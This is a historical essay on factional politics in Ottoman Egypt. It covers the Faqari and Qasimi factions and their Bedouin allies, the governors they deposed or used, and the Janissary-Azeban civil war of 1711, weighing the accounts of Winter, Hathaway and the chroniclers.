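The Habayiba were a Sa'd clan who lived at Dijwa, a large village on the Nile in Qalyubiyya. Winter describes them as upstarts. They came from a small village near Asyut, had no famous ancestors, and owed their rise to their courage and skill as horsemen. They were named after their first important chief, Habib. They lived by farming or from the work of peasants.

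After the Qasimi victory in 1711, Qaytas Bey wanted revenge on the winners. He persuaded Habib's son Salim to attack the horses of the Qasimi leader Ismail Bey while they were out at pasture. In the long feud that followed, the two sides fought with cannon and many people died. Ismail destroyed Dijwa and threatened to do the same to any village that sheltered Salim's family. The authorities impaled a village preacher on suspicion of hiding Salim. Salim fought back by raiding Ismail's villages, driving off his animals and stopping traffic on the river and the roads. He once surprised Ismail just below Ismail's palace.

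Up to this point the fighting had followed factional lines, with a Faqari bey using a Sa'd clan against a Qasimi. Pressure from Ismail then drove the Habayiba out of Egypt to Gaza, where Habib died. When Salim returned, Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab, the aged leader of the Qasimis, helped him. Abu Shanab asked the Banu Wafi, who were under his protection, to let the Habayiba camp on their land, and he sent food from his own villages.

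Factional allegiance does not explain this kindness to a Sa'd clan. The households of Abu Shanab and Ismail later went to war with each other, and Abu Shanab may already have seen some use in his young colleague's enemy. Winter gives no motive, but a quarrel within a faction, or simple pity, could lead a man to help a clan on the other side of the feud.

After Abu Shanab died, the Habayiba faced destitution. Salim went to Ismail and asked for mercy, saying he was tired of moving from valley to valley like a nomad. Ismail forgave him and let the clan go home. Salim rebuilt Dijwa and began guarding both banks of the Nile between Cairo's river port and the sea. He later fought Çerkes Mehmed Bey, became rich, and employed gardeners from Damascus. He died in 1736.

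His brother Suwaylim extended the clan's influence to most of the villages of Qalyubiyya and Sharqiyya, and his men stopped boats on the Nile and made them pay. By this time the Faqaris had all but destroyed the Qasimis. Although Suwaylim was a Sa'd chief, two Faqari leaders attacked Dijwa, first Uthman Bey and later Ibrahim al-Qazdagli, the Janissary officer who soon afterwards became the most powerful man in Egypt.

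Historians disagree about what Ibrahim achieved. Hathaway, relying mainly on al-Damurdashi, reports that Ibrahim plundered Dijwa in 1745 and destroyed the military power of the Habayiba clan, and that the surviving chiefs became ordinary taxpaying peasants elsewhere. In Winter's account, the Habayiba had warning of both attacks and sent their women and property away. Suwaylim then made terms with Ibrahim and gave up the protection money he took from villages and boats. His rule ended only when Ali Bey al-Kabir, a later head of the Qazdagli household, sent troops against him. Suwaylim fled to the Hanadi tribe in Buhayra, where Ali Bey's men caught and beheaded him. The rest of the clan dispersed.

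Winter's version of the clan's end is more convincing, because it accounts for Suwaylim's death and for a grandson who later led the clan with much less power. Al-Damurdashi finished his chronicle around 1755, before Ali Bey's campaign, and could easily have mistaken a heavy defeat for a final one. In both versions, the Faqaris broke the clan after winning the feud. They no longer needed horsemen to use against the Qasimis, and they did not want a chief who could stop boats on the way to Cairo.

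### The Hawwara of Upper Egypt

The Hawwara were a Berber people who had migrated from Algeria by way of Libya. They were well established in Upper Egypt by the late fourteenth century, according to Hathaway, who corrects Winter's claim that they arrived in the sixteenth. They belonged to neither bloc and took no part in the competition for districts in the Delta. Their power base was the land around Jirja.

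The Hawwara's independence made them valuable to both factions. Early in the eighteenth century, when the Ottomans tried to bring Jirja more directly under the provincial treasury, the Hawwara could shift the balance of power in Cairo by supporting a Faqari or a Qasimi as the district's governor. They chose case by case. In 1711 they sided with the Faqaris, while a rival chief at Akhmim supported the Qasimis, so even in Upper Egypt neighbours who quarrelled could take opposite sides in the feud.

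Winter reports that some of the Hawwara also claimed to be soldiers in the Janissaries or the Azeban and refused to pay taxes on that ground. They evidently hoped for the same protection as the craftsmen on the regiments' rolls. The English traveller Richard Pococke, who visited Egypt in the 1730s, found that the great chiefs of Upper Egypt in turn had many "Turks" in their service, men who had fled Cairo after their side lost.

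Humam, who lived at Farshut, was the greatest of these chiefs. Around 1740 he defeated his main rival in the region, and after Ibrahim al-Qazdagli died in 1754 nobody in Cairo was strong enough to restrain him. Al-Jabarti, who admired Humam and may have inflated his figures, credited him with twelve thousand oxen for ploughing, granaries that were always full, and a staff of clerks to run his estates. Humam supported scholars in Cairo and owned mamluks, as a bey would.

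He also took in the last of the Qasimis, who married into his people and learned Arabic. Beys and mamluks with no home in Cairo now depended on a tribal chief's hospitality, whereas a century earlier a bey had looked for tribesmen to serve him in the countryside.

Ali Bey ended Humam's rule. He was hunting down the remaining Qasimis and could hardly tolerate a ruler as rich and independent as Humam. The two men broke when Ali Bey quarrelled with Salih Bey, Humam's friend and ally, who took refuge at Farshut. After a cousin betrayed him, Humam left Farshut for Esna, farther south, and died there on 7 December 1769. Other chiefs surrendered or went into exile. Humam's son Darwish succeeded him at Farshut, but powerful men in Cairo pressed Darwish for money until he died penniless. In time the Hawwara lost their military power and became peasants.

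The Hawwara had stayed out of the blocs, which left them free to bargain as long as two factions were competing for their support. That freedom did not protect them once a single household ruled in Cairo. Hathaway attributes Ali Bey's revenge to the shelter they gave the Qasimis, while Winter puts more weight on Humam's power. The two explanations are compatible, since a weaker chief could not have sheltered Ali Bey's enemies for long.

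### Older quarrels and tribes without a side

Bedouin tribes were fighting one another in the Delta long before the Faqari and Qasimi factions existed. In 1471 the Mamluk sultan gave a chief of the Haram command over the Bedouin of Sharqiyya and ordered the arrest of every member of two other tribes, the Sa'd and the Wa'il. For the next thirty years the Wa'il were the main enemies of the Haram, and their fighting and robbery made travel through the district almost impossible. Yet in 1472 men of both tribes marched to the northern edge of Cairo, where they plundered the shops and stole the residents' clothes.

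The Haram switched allegiance when it suited them. As the Ottoman army advanced through Syria in 1516, the son of their leading chief rebelled against the last Mamluk sultan and offered Selim I his services. Selim confirmed the family's position in Sharqiyya. A later Ottoman governor drove the family out, but it reappeared in Mansura in the 1720s.

The Sa'd are much harder to trace. They do not appear in Hathaway's evidence between the arrests of 1471 and al-Shirbini's satire of the late seventeenth century, when readers apparently took the pair "Sa'd and Haram" for granted. So although tribal rivalry was older than the factions, the rivalry between the Sa'd and the Haram may not have been. Hathaway suggests that the Haram always needed an opponent and that the Sa'd replaced the Wa'il. The feud in Cairo may also have helped sort local quarrels into two camps, since a chief whose enemy had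 a Faqari patron would look for a Qasimi one.

Neither bloc ever had a single leader. Each was a loose collection of tribes, and a man with the title "shaykh of the Haram" was usually the head of one strong family within it. Hathaway thinks that grandees such as Hasan Agha Bilifya and Ivaz Bey may have given the blocs what unity they had, while the tribes gave the grandees a following in the countryside. If so, the alliance helped hold each bloc together, which would help explain why the blocs mattered less after the factions had gone.

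The chroniclers of the early eighteenth century consistently put the Sa'd with the Faqaris and the Haram with the Qasimis, but these alliances depended heavily on particular patrons. Later in the century the Haram supported Hüseyin Bey al-Sabunci, who became a client of Ibrahim al-Qazdagli, a product of the Faqari faction. The Haram had a long-standing tie to the founder of Hüseyin's household and maintained it. The Zayidiyya had also followed one household from master to mamluk.

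Tribes outside the blocs changed partners more freely. In 1699 the sultan sent Ivaz Bey with a thousand soldiers to drive the Banu Wafi out of Egypt, and the tribe's leader died in the campaign. (Ivaz was a Qasimi leader, although Winter calls him a Faqari.) Within about twenty years another Qasimi leader, Abu Shanab, was protecting the Banu Wafi. Earlier, in the 1640s, tribal horsemen had helped the Faqaris defeat their rivals, and in 1659 tribal horsemen helped the government defeat the Faqari governor of Jirja. The Hawwara and other tribes of Upper Egypt took part in these campaigns, and they seem to have decided case by case which side to support.

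### "Against the Arabs united"

One remark in al-Qinali's chronicle appears to contradict all of this. Doss, but not Hathaway, translates it as saying that the two factions were "against the Arabs united", which would make the division between soldiers and tribesmen deeper than the one between the factions.

Earlier in the same sentence, al-Qinali pairs each faction with a Bedouin partner, the Faqaris with the Sa'd and the Qasimis with the Haram, so he can hardly have meant that both factions stood united against all Bedouin. He may have had in mind other tribes that raided villages and caravans and were allied with neither faction.

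The text is also weak evidence. Doss translates from a manuscript in Vienna, one of five surviving copies, and warns that the Arabic has no punctuation. The phrase about soldiers and civilians in the same sentence could mean the whole population or the two opposing sides. The openings of two closely related chronicles that Hathaway also translates contain no similar remark about the Arabs.

Events are better evidence, and they give the remark some support. The attack on the pilgrims in the early 1690s was revenge for a raid on Bedouin grain carriers. One of the two beys who led that raid was the Faqari leader Ibrahim Bey, son of Dhu'l-Faqar. The beys attacked the camp before sunrise. The tribesmen mistook them for an enemy force and fought back, but fled when they realised who the attackers were.

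Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab, a Qasimi, commanded the caravan that suffered for it. Darwish Bey, the other leader of the dawn raid, rode out to bring him home. In this affair, the fighting was indeed between the sultan's officers and the tribesmen.

The expedition against the Banu Wafi in 1699 followed the same pattern. When a tribe threatened the pilgrimage, the grain or the safety of Cairo, beys marched against it on behalf of the state, largely regardless of faction. Both sides recruited tribesmen when the beys fought one another over offices and tax farms. The claim that the feud cut across the divide between soldiers and tribesmen therefore holds for fights among the beys, but not for every conflict in the province.

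## Ottoman governors as allies, arbiters and targets

The sultan's governor usually had few men of his own and soon left, while a tribal chief brought horsemen to an alliance and often held his land for life. Both factions still wanted the governor's support because he could give them offices and make their wars lawful.

### What a governor could and could not do

In the sixteenth century, according to Winter, the sultan's edicts on Egypt mostly confirmed what the governor had already proposed, even for one soldier's pay rise. Later governors had less authority, but they could still appoint beys, and they took money from candidates for the rank. They could also reduce the number of beys, as one governor did in 1609 when he cut it to twelve. But the beys who had helped him against the rebel soldiers that year became stronger, as Hathaway points out in Daly. About twenty years later, the beys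 were confident enough to remove a governor themselves.

A governor could also decide who was a rebel. With an order from him, a faction could attack its rivals as enemies of the sultan. Dhu'l-Faqar Bey did this when he turned on the Zayidiyya. In a crisis, the governor could raise the sultan's banner and summon all loyal servants to stand under it. Soldiers who stayed away risked expulsion from the army or worse, so it was hard to wait and see who would win.

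The governor's great weakness was his short time in office. Winter counts 110 governors in the 281 years before the French invasion, an average of about two and a half years each. When a governor left office, his successor checked his accounts and held him until he had paid what he owed the treasury. In 1620 one governor escaped during this audit, and a cannonball fired at his boat in the port of Alexandria missed him. Many governors tried to get rich quickly, which gave the beys and officers grounds for complaint.

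A governor also had few soldiers he could trust. Baldwin writes in *The Deposition of Defterdār Aḥmed Pasha and the Rule of Law* that a governor brought only a small personal following and could govern effectively only by working with the households and the regiments. Hathaway describes larger followings, and a few governors came with imperial troops for a particular task. Kara Ibrahim Pasha, for example, arrived in 1670 with 2,000 men and transferred supervision of the holy cities' endowments from the beys to officers of the Janissaries and the Azeban. Even his force was smaller than the one that the Faqari governor of Upper Egypt had led into Cairo in 1658, which numbered more than 3,000.

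Factions could reach the sultan without going through the governor. The chief black eunuch, an African who ran the sultan's harem, also oversaw the endowments for Mecca and Medina. From 1644 the sultans routinely exiled dismissed chief eunuchs to Cairo, where they set up households like those of the beys. One of them, Yusuf Agha, seems to have helped the Faqaris become dominant in the 1680s and 1690s, and his agent was an ally of Hasan Agha Bilifya's household. Leading beys could also send complaints to Istanbul or go there in person. A governor might therefore back one faction while the government that had appointed him favoured the other.

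### Sharing out the posts

Hathaway begins her book with the conventional account of the feud, in which each governor arrived from Istanbul and divided the provincial offices between the Faqaris and the Qasimis. In her chapter in Daly, she writes that the government's ideal seems to have been a Faqari pilgrimage commander and a Qasimi treasurer, so that each faction had one of the two richest posts. She doubts that the government often achieved this, because each faction wanted both posts and their revenues. The posts could also be reversed, as they were just before 1691, when the Qasimi Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab commanded the pilgrimage and Ismail Bey, the son-in-law of the Faqari Hasan Agha Bilifya, was treasurer.

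Several governors took sides. In 1691 the government stopped dividing the two posts between the factions and let Faqaris hold both, when Ibrahim Bey, son of Dhu'l-Faqar, replaced Abu Shanab as pilgrimage commander. Ibrahim wanted Faqari supremacy. He undid Kara Ibrahim Pasha's reform and had the endowments handed to a group of beys who were almost all Faqaris. A few years later he plotted with the governor to assassinate Abu Shanab. The plot failed, Istanbul appointed a governor who favoured Abu Shanab, and Ibrahim died in the plague of 1696.

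The case for a deliberate policy of division rests partly on comparison. Shah Abbas had encouraged the feud between Iran's two factions, and Ottoman governors in Lebanon and Palestine tended to favour the Qays over the Yemen. Hathaway's evidence for Egypt is less direct, since she infers the policy from who held the posts and cites no order from the sultan to keep the two sides equal. Some leaders in Cairo also wanted a balance. Hasan Agha was careful to stay on working terms with the Qasimis, and after his death in 1704 his son-in-law appears to have shared power with Abu Shanab. So an even division of posts could have come from a bargain among the grandees as easily as from a plan in Istanbul.

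The government probably preferred two factions to one, but it had few means of keeping them equal. Hathaway writes that when one grew too strong, the government could only shift its support to the other. It relied on this policy of division because it was too weak to rule the beys directly. The policy also did little to keep the peace, since the favoured faction had a strong incentive to ruin the other while the support lasted.

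### The removal of Musa Pasha

In 1623 the soldiers in Egypt refused to accept a new governor. Istanbul gave way, and the garrison of Alexandria drove the new governor away when he arrived. In 1631 the beys removed a governor who was already in office.

Musa Pasha had quarrelled with Qaytas Bey, a leading bey who had challenged his authority. (The Faqari leader of the same name lived a generation or more later.) When Qaytas came to greet him at a feast, Musa had him killed. The other beys deposed the governor, appointed one of themselves acting governor, and reported this to Istanbul. The sultan's government accepted the result and sent a new governor.

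According to Winter, Istanbul could accept this because the beys did not refuse what it wanted: formal recognition of the sultan, the annual tribute, and soldiers for his wars when he asked, usually up to 3,000 men. The beys also gained from the vacancy, because one of them governed until the new governor arrived. Beys and officers removed governors in much the same way for the rest of the century and throughout the next.

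There is only thin evidence that the two factions acted jointly in this affair, though it looks that way and they may have. The factions were only beginning to take shape in 1631, and neither Winter nor Hathaway assigns Qaytas to one in describing his death. The beys certainly shared a rank, and if a governor could kill one of them at a feast, the others were in danger too.

After Musa's fall, the government backed two Faqaris: Ali Bey, the governor of Jirja, and Ridvan Bey, the new pilgrimage commander.

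### Ridvan Bey and the crisis of 1647

Ridvan was pilgrimage commander for twenty-five years, long enough to outlast about ten governors at the usual rate of turnover. He built a market quarter in Cairo that still carries his name, and he helped lead the rebuilding of the Ka'ba in Mecca after a flood brought it down in 1630. Ali Bey's grain from Upper Egypt fed Cairo. Together the two men controlled much of what the governor needed to do his job.

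Sultan Murad IV and several governors tried to get rid of Ridvan. One method was to promote him to governor of Abyssinia, the Ottoman territory on the African shore of the Red Sea, which would have amounted to exile. Ridvan hurried to Istanbul, declared his loyalty to the court and came back with his post. A bey could therefore bypass a hostile governor and appeal to the sultan, provided he never seemed to question the sultan's right to decide.

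The most serious challenge came in 1647 from two Qasimi beys, Qansuh and Mamay, who wanted Ridvan's and Ali's posts and had the governor's support. Both sides lobbied Istanbul, where the Faqaris had more success. Ridvan then called Ali from Jirja. Ali camped below the Citadel with a huge force of soldiers and Bedouin and gave money and food to the regiments. The assembled troops acclaimed him as the man to investigate a charge that Qansuh and Mamay had embezzled treasury money.

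The two beys' supporters begged them not to go into the Citadel for questioning, but the beys went, perhaps because they trusted the governor to protect them. Their captors strangled them that night, and men carried their coffins down from the Citadel the next day.

Ali refused to pay the governor the usual visit of respect and was slow to obey an order to return to Jirja. When the governor told the army to march against him, the Janissaries replied that their duty was to guard the Citadel, and the two regiments that attended the governor said theirs was to collect taxes. The cavalry admitted that such expeditions were their job but sided with Ali. The victors then purged the regiments of the dead men's supporters and secured their own offices for life.

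In this crisis a governor sided with the weaker faction against the stronger one and failed completely. Istanbul did not back him, the regiments did not obey him, and his allies were killed as a result.

### Mehmed Bey's revolt

Mehmed Bey, who succeeded Ali at Jirja, tried much the same thing twelve years later. He was presumably the governor of Upper Egypt whom Thévenot had watched enter Cairo in 1658. He too made a show of force below the Citadel, but this time the regiments did not support him.

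The court in Istanbul had also changed its attitude. An adviser who knew Egypt persuaded it that Mehmed Bey hoped to become an independent ruler, and the sultan appointed him governor of Abyssinia. Ridvan had responded to the same offer by going to Istanbul to plead his loyalty. Mehmed Bey refused, openly disobeying the sultan.

The governor, Şehsuvaroğlu Mehmed Pasha, knew that other beys sympathised with the rebel, so he presented the campaign as a religious duty. He obtained a ruling from the scholars of Cairo that Mehmed Bey was a rebel and a traitor, which meant that a bey who stayed at home would have been siding with a condemned man. He also called the expedition a holy war, a term that Ottomans normally kept for wars against unbelievers and heretics. In the parade before the army left, dervishes carried the Prophet's standard and descendants of the Prophet marched with them.

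The army crushed the revolt at Mehmed Bey's headquarters in Manfalut, Upper Egypt, and he was put to death on 8 March 1659. The governor who had defeated him was executed in Cairo soon afterward, after his superiors accused him of embezzling a sum as large as the annual tribute. A second order from Istanbul, to send him to the capital unharmed, arrived too late.

### The rise and death of Ahmed Bey Bushnaq

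With Ridvan dead and Mehmed Bey's army destroyed, the Faqaris were still powerful but much more vulnerable. The government had meanwhile found a man to use against them, the Qasimi leader Ahmed Bey Bushnaq ("the Bosnian").

Hathaway thinks Ahmed may have belonged to a group of Bosnians whom Istanbul placed inside the Qasimi faction. Her main clue is that Turkish chronicles give Ahmed, his brother and his supposed nephew Abu Shanab the surname "Yeni Kapı", or "New Gate", which was a district of Istanbul near the palace of the sultan's mother. She acknowledges that the name could also mean a gate in Cairo's Citadel, but no Arabic chronicle uses that gate as a surname. The surname alone would not prove that the government sent them, although it fits with the favour the government showed Ahmed.

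In 1660 the governor, Mustafa Pasha, formed a coalition with Ahmed's Qasimis and the Azeban regiment. After a series of battles in the countryside, the Qasimis massacred a group of Faqari beys at Tarrana on 27 October. Mustafa had the same Qasimi partners as the governor in 1647, but now a regiment was willing to fight beside them and Istanbul no longer protected the Faqari leaders.

According to Hathaway, the beys' violence alarmed the Ottoman court, which hurried to execute Ahmed. In Winter's account, another governor, Ibrahim Pasha, had him assassinated in 1662, two years after his victory. The two historians differ on the timing and manner of his death, but both describe the Ottoman authorities killing a leader they had helped to win. Ahmed had been useful against the Faqaris. Once they were broken, he was the strongest bey in Egypt, and the government had the same reason to fear him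 as it had once had to fear Ridvan.

Killing him did not give the governors back their old power. Istanbul tried to send clerks to run Egypt's finances and to raise its yearly revenue from 23 million paras to 30 million, but the soldiers in Egypt blocked both plans. The regiments gained most from the beys' losses, and the next governor to provoke a general revolt had to deal with them.

### Ahmed Pasha and the seven regiments

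Ahmed Pasha arrived in the mid-1670s planning to reform the province's finances and administration. He imposed extraordinary taxes and cut the income of some army units. In February 1676 soldiers from all seven regiments forcibly removed him from the Citadel, put him under house arrest and asked the sultan for a new governor.

Baldwin points out that seventeen days after Ahmed Pasha's deposition, the soldiers began a case at a court in the Citadel. They wanted a judge to give certain customs the force of law, so that later governors could not resume what Ahmed Pasha had been doing. The court's certificate survives, although almost all its registers from the period are lost.

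Baldwin argues that the case shows the soldiers believed in legal limits on the governor's authority and saw the courts as the place to enforce them, though he does not claim that they had written a constitution. They still appealed to the older idea of a bond between the sultan and his soldiers when it suited them. His argument is persuasive about their methods, but their motives were more ordinary, since the customs they defended protected their own incomes. The court's ruling had force only as long as they were able to throw out another governor.

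This is the century's clearest case of armed servants acting as a class. The Janissaries and the Azeban, who fought each other in the streets in 1711, were on the same side. But their dispute was with the sultan's representative over money, and they did not ally with the townspeople and peasants who paid for most of the soldiers' privileges.

### Which faction was the sultan's?

The two versions of the legend of Selim's tournament disagree about which faction had the Ottoman soldiers on its side and which had the people of Egypt, and events support neither version. Istanbul backed the Faqaris after 1631 and seems to have leaned towards them in 1647, while its governor was helping the Qasimis. It supported the Qasimis in the late 1650s, but in 1662 the Ottoman authorities killed their leader. In 1691 Istanbul let the Faqaris have both great posts. Mehmed Bey's defiance fits the idea of a Faqari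 party hostile to the sultan, but Ridvan, the greatest Faqari of the century, kept his position by professing his loyalty.

Hathaway's chapter in Daly offers a subtler version of the contrast, suggesting that the factions may have grown out of competition between Ottoman and non-Ottoman elements in Egypt's army, with the Qasimis expressing a new Circassian pride. That might explain some of the names and emblems of the 1630s and 1640s, but not the 1650s, when the leading Qasimi was a Bosnian backed by the government.

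The phrase "people of Egypt" is misleading. Baldwin notes that contemporary writers used it for the soldiers stationed there, and that its Turkish equivalent excluded civilians. If the legend uses the phrase in that sense, it sets the sultan's army from outside against the army already in Egypt, and gives no reason to think that peasants or shopkeepers saw either faction as their own.

### Two kinds of alliance

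Governors usually turned to one faction when the other had grown strong enough to ignore them. They needed beys who had lost out and were willing to fight, but that was not enough, as Qansuh and Mamay discovered. This worked in 1660, when the governor had soldiers who would fight and Istanbul had turned against the dominant side. In the 1690s, however, a governor joined the stronger faction. The governor in 1711 also sided with most of the Faqaris and lost.

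Beys or soldiers united against a governor when he threatened something they all had, such as their lives in 1631 and their pay in 1676. Both times they did not challenge the sultan's authority but asked him for another governor, which made it easy for Istanbul to give in. Mehmed Bey had sympathisers among the beys, but he had defied the sultan himself, and they did not save him.

These cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. The regiments chose differently in the failure of 1647 than in the successes of 1659 and 1660, but Istanbul's attitude also changed over those years. Soldiers deciding whether to obey a governor must have wondered whether the sultan would support him.

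## Regiments as allies: the civil war of 1711

The seven regiments, which had all acted together to throw out Ahmed Pasha in 1676, fought one another in 1711. A dispute over who should run the Janissaries drew in the other regiments, the beys, the governor and tribesmen from Upper Egypt, so the war involved every kind of ally at once.

### What the regiments lived on

A soldier's basic income was a monthly salary from the provincial treasury. As tax farming spread, the treasury found it harder to pay on time, and the three cavalry regiments suffered most because their salaries were already the lowest. They also had the worst duties, which were carrying messages, collecting taxes in the districts and keeping order in the countryside.

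The Janissaries had better ways to make up for late pay. They policed Cairo, and by the eighteenth century their commander had taken over most of the market inspector's work, including checking weights and measures, so craftsmen who paid the Janissaries for protection were paying the regiment that inspected their scales. Janissaries also guarded the pilgrimage caravan, which gave them business contacts in Arabia that no other regiment could match.

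Some officers effectively became merchants. Uthman al-Qazdagli, who dominated the regiment in the 1730s, left holdings in several Red Sea ships and a stock of coffee at Jidda, the port of Mecca. When the head of Cairo's overseas merchants died, Uthman walked behind the coffin from the mosque of al-Azhar to the tomb.

In about 1699 an ally of Mustafa al-Qazdagli, the founder of Uthman's household, moved the provincial mint from the governor's council to a site inside the Janissaries' gate in the Citadel and made himself director of the mint. Hathaway suggests that the Janissaries wanted to stop the debasement of the para, the silver coin in which they drew their salaries. The move displeased the palace in Istanbul, and it must also have alarmed the other regiments, whose pay now depended on coins struck inside the Janissaries' gate.

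Only the Azeban, by now the second-largest regiment, could challenge the Janissaries. The Azeban held village tax farms and collected a tax on public entertainments such as festive processions. These were useful revenues, but the Janissaries had the customs, the coffee trade, many of Cairo's craftsmen and now the mint.

### Officers and barracks commanders

Regiments were divided internally. The nominal commander, the *agha*, often had less power than his lieutenant, the *kahya*. A man usually became *kahya* after commanding a barracks room and then serving as a *çavuş*, a middle-ranking officer. Senior officers wore a wide-sleeved gown open at the front, while barracks commanders and their men wore loose trousers, so the division was visible in the street.

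Promotion to bey raised an officer's rank but separated him from his soldiers, so officers did not always welcome it. Their enemies sometimes arranged a promotion to bring about this separation. Hasan Agha Bilifya became a bey in 1676 or 1677 and was back in a regiment by 1678.

More and more soldiers belonged to a patron's household. Hathaway compared two pay registers that Ottoman scribes drew up for campaigns abroad, one from 1675–77 and one from 1737–38. The share of listed Janissaries who were followers of a patron rose from 36 to 58 percent, and among the Azeban it rose from 29 to 42 percent. These figures are rough, because the registers covered perhaps a tenth to a quarter of each regiment and the scribes often copied names from older lists.

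The earlier register lists no barracks commander with a following among the Janissaries, but the later one lists 24, with 126 followers between them. Barracks commanders lived close to their men and could easily build a party among them. Between the dates of the two registers, two commanders of this rank tried to control the whole regiment.

### Küçük Mehmed

The first was Küçük Mehmed, the Janissaries' chief barracks commander. He was on bad terms with the senior officers and lost his place in the regiment twice, in 1680 and 1686. The second time, Hasan Agha found him a post in a cavalry regiment.

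He returned in the early 1690s with the help of Dhu'l-Faqar's son, Ibrahim Bey, who wanted to make the Faqaris supreme. Three Qasimi officers stood in the way. An assassin killed one of them, and Ibrahim got the governor to promote the other two to the rank of bey, which removed them from the regiment. One of these two, Selim Efendi, had been the regiment's chief scribe. He lost his life within a few years.

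Al-Jabarti portrays Küçük Mehmed as a defender of common soldiers and townspeople against the grandees. Hathaway found an order of 1696 showing that he had owed 3,000 gold pieces to Selim Efendi and other sums to two more Janissary officers and two customs officials, which makes his motives look less pure. The debts do not prove that his sympathy for poorer men was false, since he could have resented the senior officers on his own account and still spoken for others who resented them.

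His opponents could also appeal to the soldiers. In al-Damurdashi's account, the *kahya* Mustafa al-Qazdagli had Selim Efendi expelled by accusing him of withholding money from the men's salaries. Mustafa and Küçük Mehmed then fought for control of the regiment, and Küçük Mehmed exiled Mustafa to Arabia.

In 1694 Hasan Agha persuaded Ibrahim to let Mustafa return. Mustafa then apparently sent a mercenary from one of his rural districts to kill Küçük Mehmed. The chroniclers disagree about who the killer was, and Ahmed Çelebi says only that he was not worth the price of a slipper on Küçük Mehmed's foot. Mustafa's party ran the regiment from then on and killed or exiled its opponents.

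Rank explains this affair better than the contest between Faqaris and Qasimis, which cannot account for it because Ibrahim, Hasan Agha and Mustafa were all Faqaris. Senior officers were acquiring village tax farms that the beys wanted, so a bey had reason to support a barracks commander who could weaken those officers. Hasan Agha was also a senior officer, but he gained from Ibrahim's Faqari programme and went along with it for a time.

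The division among the Faqaris outlived Ibrahim, who died in 1696. The following year Hasan Agha and his partners deposed the governor, Ismail Pasha, for supporting one of Ibrahim's freedmen against an ally of theirs. Hasan Agha asked the Qasimi leader Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab to take part. Some Faqaris had therefore already worked with Qasimis against other Faqaris.

### Ifranj Ahmed and the Janissaries who left

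Ifranj Ahmed later held the same post as Küçük Mehmed. His name means "Ahmed the European" or "Ahmed the Frank". Executed Today, a website on the history of executions, suggests that the name stood out because most Janissaries were by then born locally. The register of 1675–77 gives some reason to doubt this, since it lists Janissaries from Bosnia, Albania, Georgia and Hungary, and one whom the scribes called a Frank. But it records no place of origin for most of the men.

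Historians know much more about Ifranj Ahmed's time than about the beys of the 1640s. Three of the chronicles Hathaway uses end between 1714 and 1716, so they were written within a few years of the war. She considers Abdulkerim's Turkish chronicle, which ends in 1716, the clearest account of it.

Eight Janissaries led the opposition to Ifranj Ahmed, and in her account their expulsion from the regiment set off the war. Most were middle- or senior-ranking officers. One came from Nigde in central Anatolia and another from Ayntab, farther south-east. A third, "Blind" Abdullah, was a *çavuş*.

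Hathaway considers two possible bonds between the eight and the men who later followed them. The first is shared origin, since at least three of the eight came from Anatolia, as did many members of the Qazdagli household. The second is a shared interest in the path of promotion from barracks commander to *kahya*, which Ifranj Ahmed had disrupted. If a man could rule the regiment from the barracks, the higher posts lost much of their value to those who held them or were waiting for them. The second is more convincing, because the movement soon attracted officers from outside the Qazdagli circle.

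The largest defection came in March 1710. Mustafa al-Qazdagli had died in 1704, but about 600 of his followers were still in the regiment. They agreed they could not accept Ifranj Ahmed as chief barracks commander, and moved to the Azeban. Fifteen officers followed them according to most of the chronicles, or twenty according to Ahmed Çelebi.

Hasan, who now led the household, was away commanding the pilgrimage caravan's troops. Two other Qazdaglis were also away, one commanding at Jidda and the other leading the force that met the returning pilgrims. All three joined the Azeban when they got home in April. The Janissaries thus lost the men who held their main posts on the pilgrimage, along with some of their best connections to the coffee trade.

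Six hundred men were a minority in a regiment of several thousand, but they were valuable to the Azeban because they arrived as an organised group under officers they already obeyed. Their departure also turned an internal Janissary dispute into one between regiments, since the Azeban were now sheltering Ifranj Ahmed's enemies.

Officers of the Gedik household, another group in the Janissaries, fought beside the Qazdaglis. The two households were potential rivals, and the Gediks had the favour of Ismail Bey, the son of the Qasimi leader Ivaz Bey. Hathaway concludes that the Qazdaglis put the privileges of senior officers ahead of their own household's advantage. Perhaps they did, but they also had something to gain, since they had risen through the same ranks and hoped to do so again.

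So when the beys took sides, one of the strongest Faqari households in the garrison was already in the regiment that fought alongside the Qasimis.

### From a regimental quarrel to a civil war

Winter calls Ifranj Ahmed "just an excuse" in a passage that Executed Today reproduces. He thinks the main cause was the other regiments' anger, especially that of the Azeban, at the Janissaries' privileges and profits. Hathaway emphasizes promotion instead, but the two explanations apply to different people. Envy of the Janissaries can explain why the Azeban took in the defectors and why other regiments supported them, but not why 600 Janissaries left the richest regiment in Egypt.

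The beys brought their own quarrels into the war. Most of the Faqari beys sided with Ifranj Ahmed, much as Ibrahim Bey had sided with Küçük Mehmed, and the Qasimis joined the Azeban. The Faqari grandee Qaytas Bey had fallen out with his faction's leader and fought for the Qasimis. He turned against them the next year, so he had probably not come to believe that they deserved to rule Egypt.

The governorship of Upper Egypt, over which two beys had quarrelled, also had military value, and its Faqari holder brought Bedouin reinforcements to Ifranj Ahmed. Many were probably Hawwara, who took the Faqari side in this war. The tribes cared much more about the grain district of Jirja than about the rules of promotion in a Cairo barracks.

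The regiments' actions had determined whether earlier Faqari governors of Upper Egypt succeeded in Cairo. In 1711 most of the Janissaries supported the Faqaris, but the rest of the garrison gave them little support. Horsemen from the south could help the Faqaris but could not replace the other six regiments.

The Ottoman governor also supported Ifranj Ahmed. His support let the Faqari side claim to be defending lawful authority, but it brought few extra soldiers. He could not stay out of the fighting, because he shared the Citadel with both main regiments. The Ottoman government was at war with Russia and in no position to rescue him.

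Estimates of how long the fighting lasted range from a little over two months to three. Ivaz Bey, one of the two chief men on the Qasimi side, was killed, but the faction did not depend on a single patron. His son Ismail took over his following, the elderly Abu Shanab became leader of the faction, and the Qasimis fought on and won.

Ifranj Ahmed tried to escape on 22 June 1711. According to al-Damurdashi, he and a companion had got through the Mahjar Gate when men at a guard post caught them. The captors were taking them to the Azeban barracks when one man struck Ifranj Ahmed in the neck and cut off his head. The man carried the head to the barracks, where the senior officers rewarded him. Several other Faqari leaders were also beheaded.

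Al-Damurdashi's chronicle was finished more than forty years after the events, though Executed Today describes him as an Azeban officer writing at the time. Hathaway thinks one of al-Damurdashi's associates may have written it. The scene may well be accurate in outline, but the account comes from the winning regiment.

### What the victory changed

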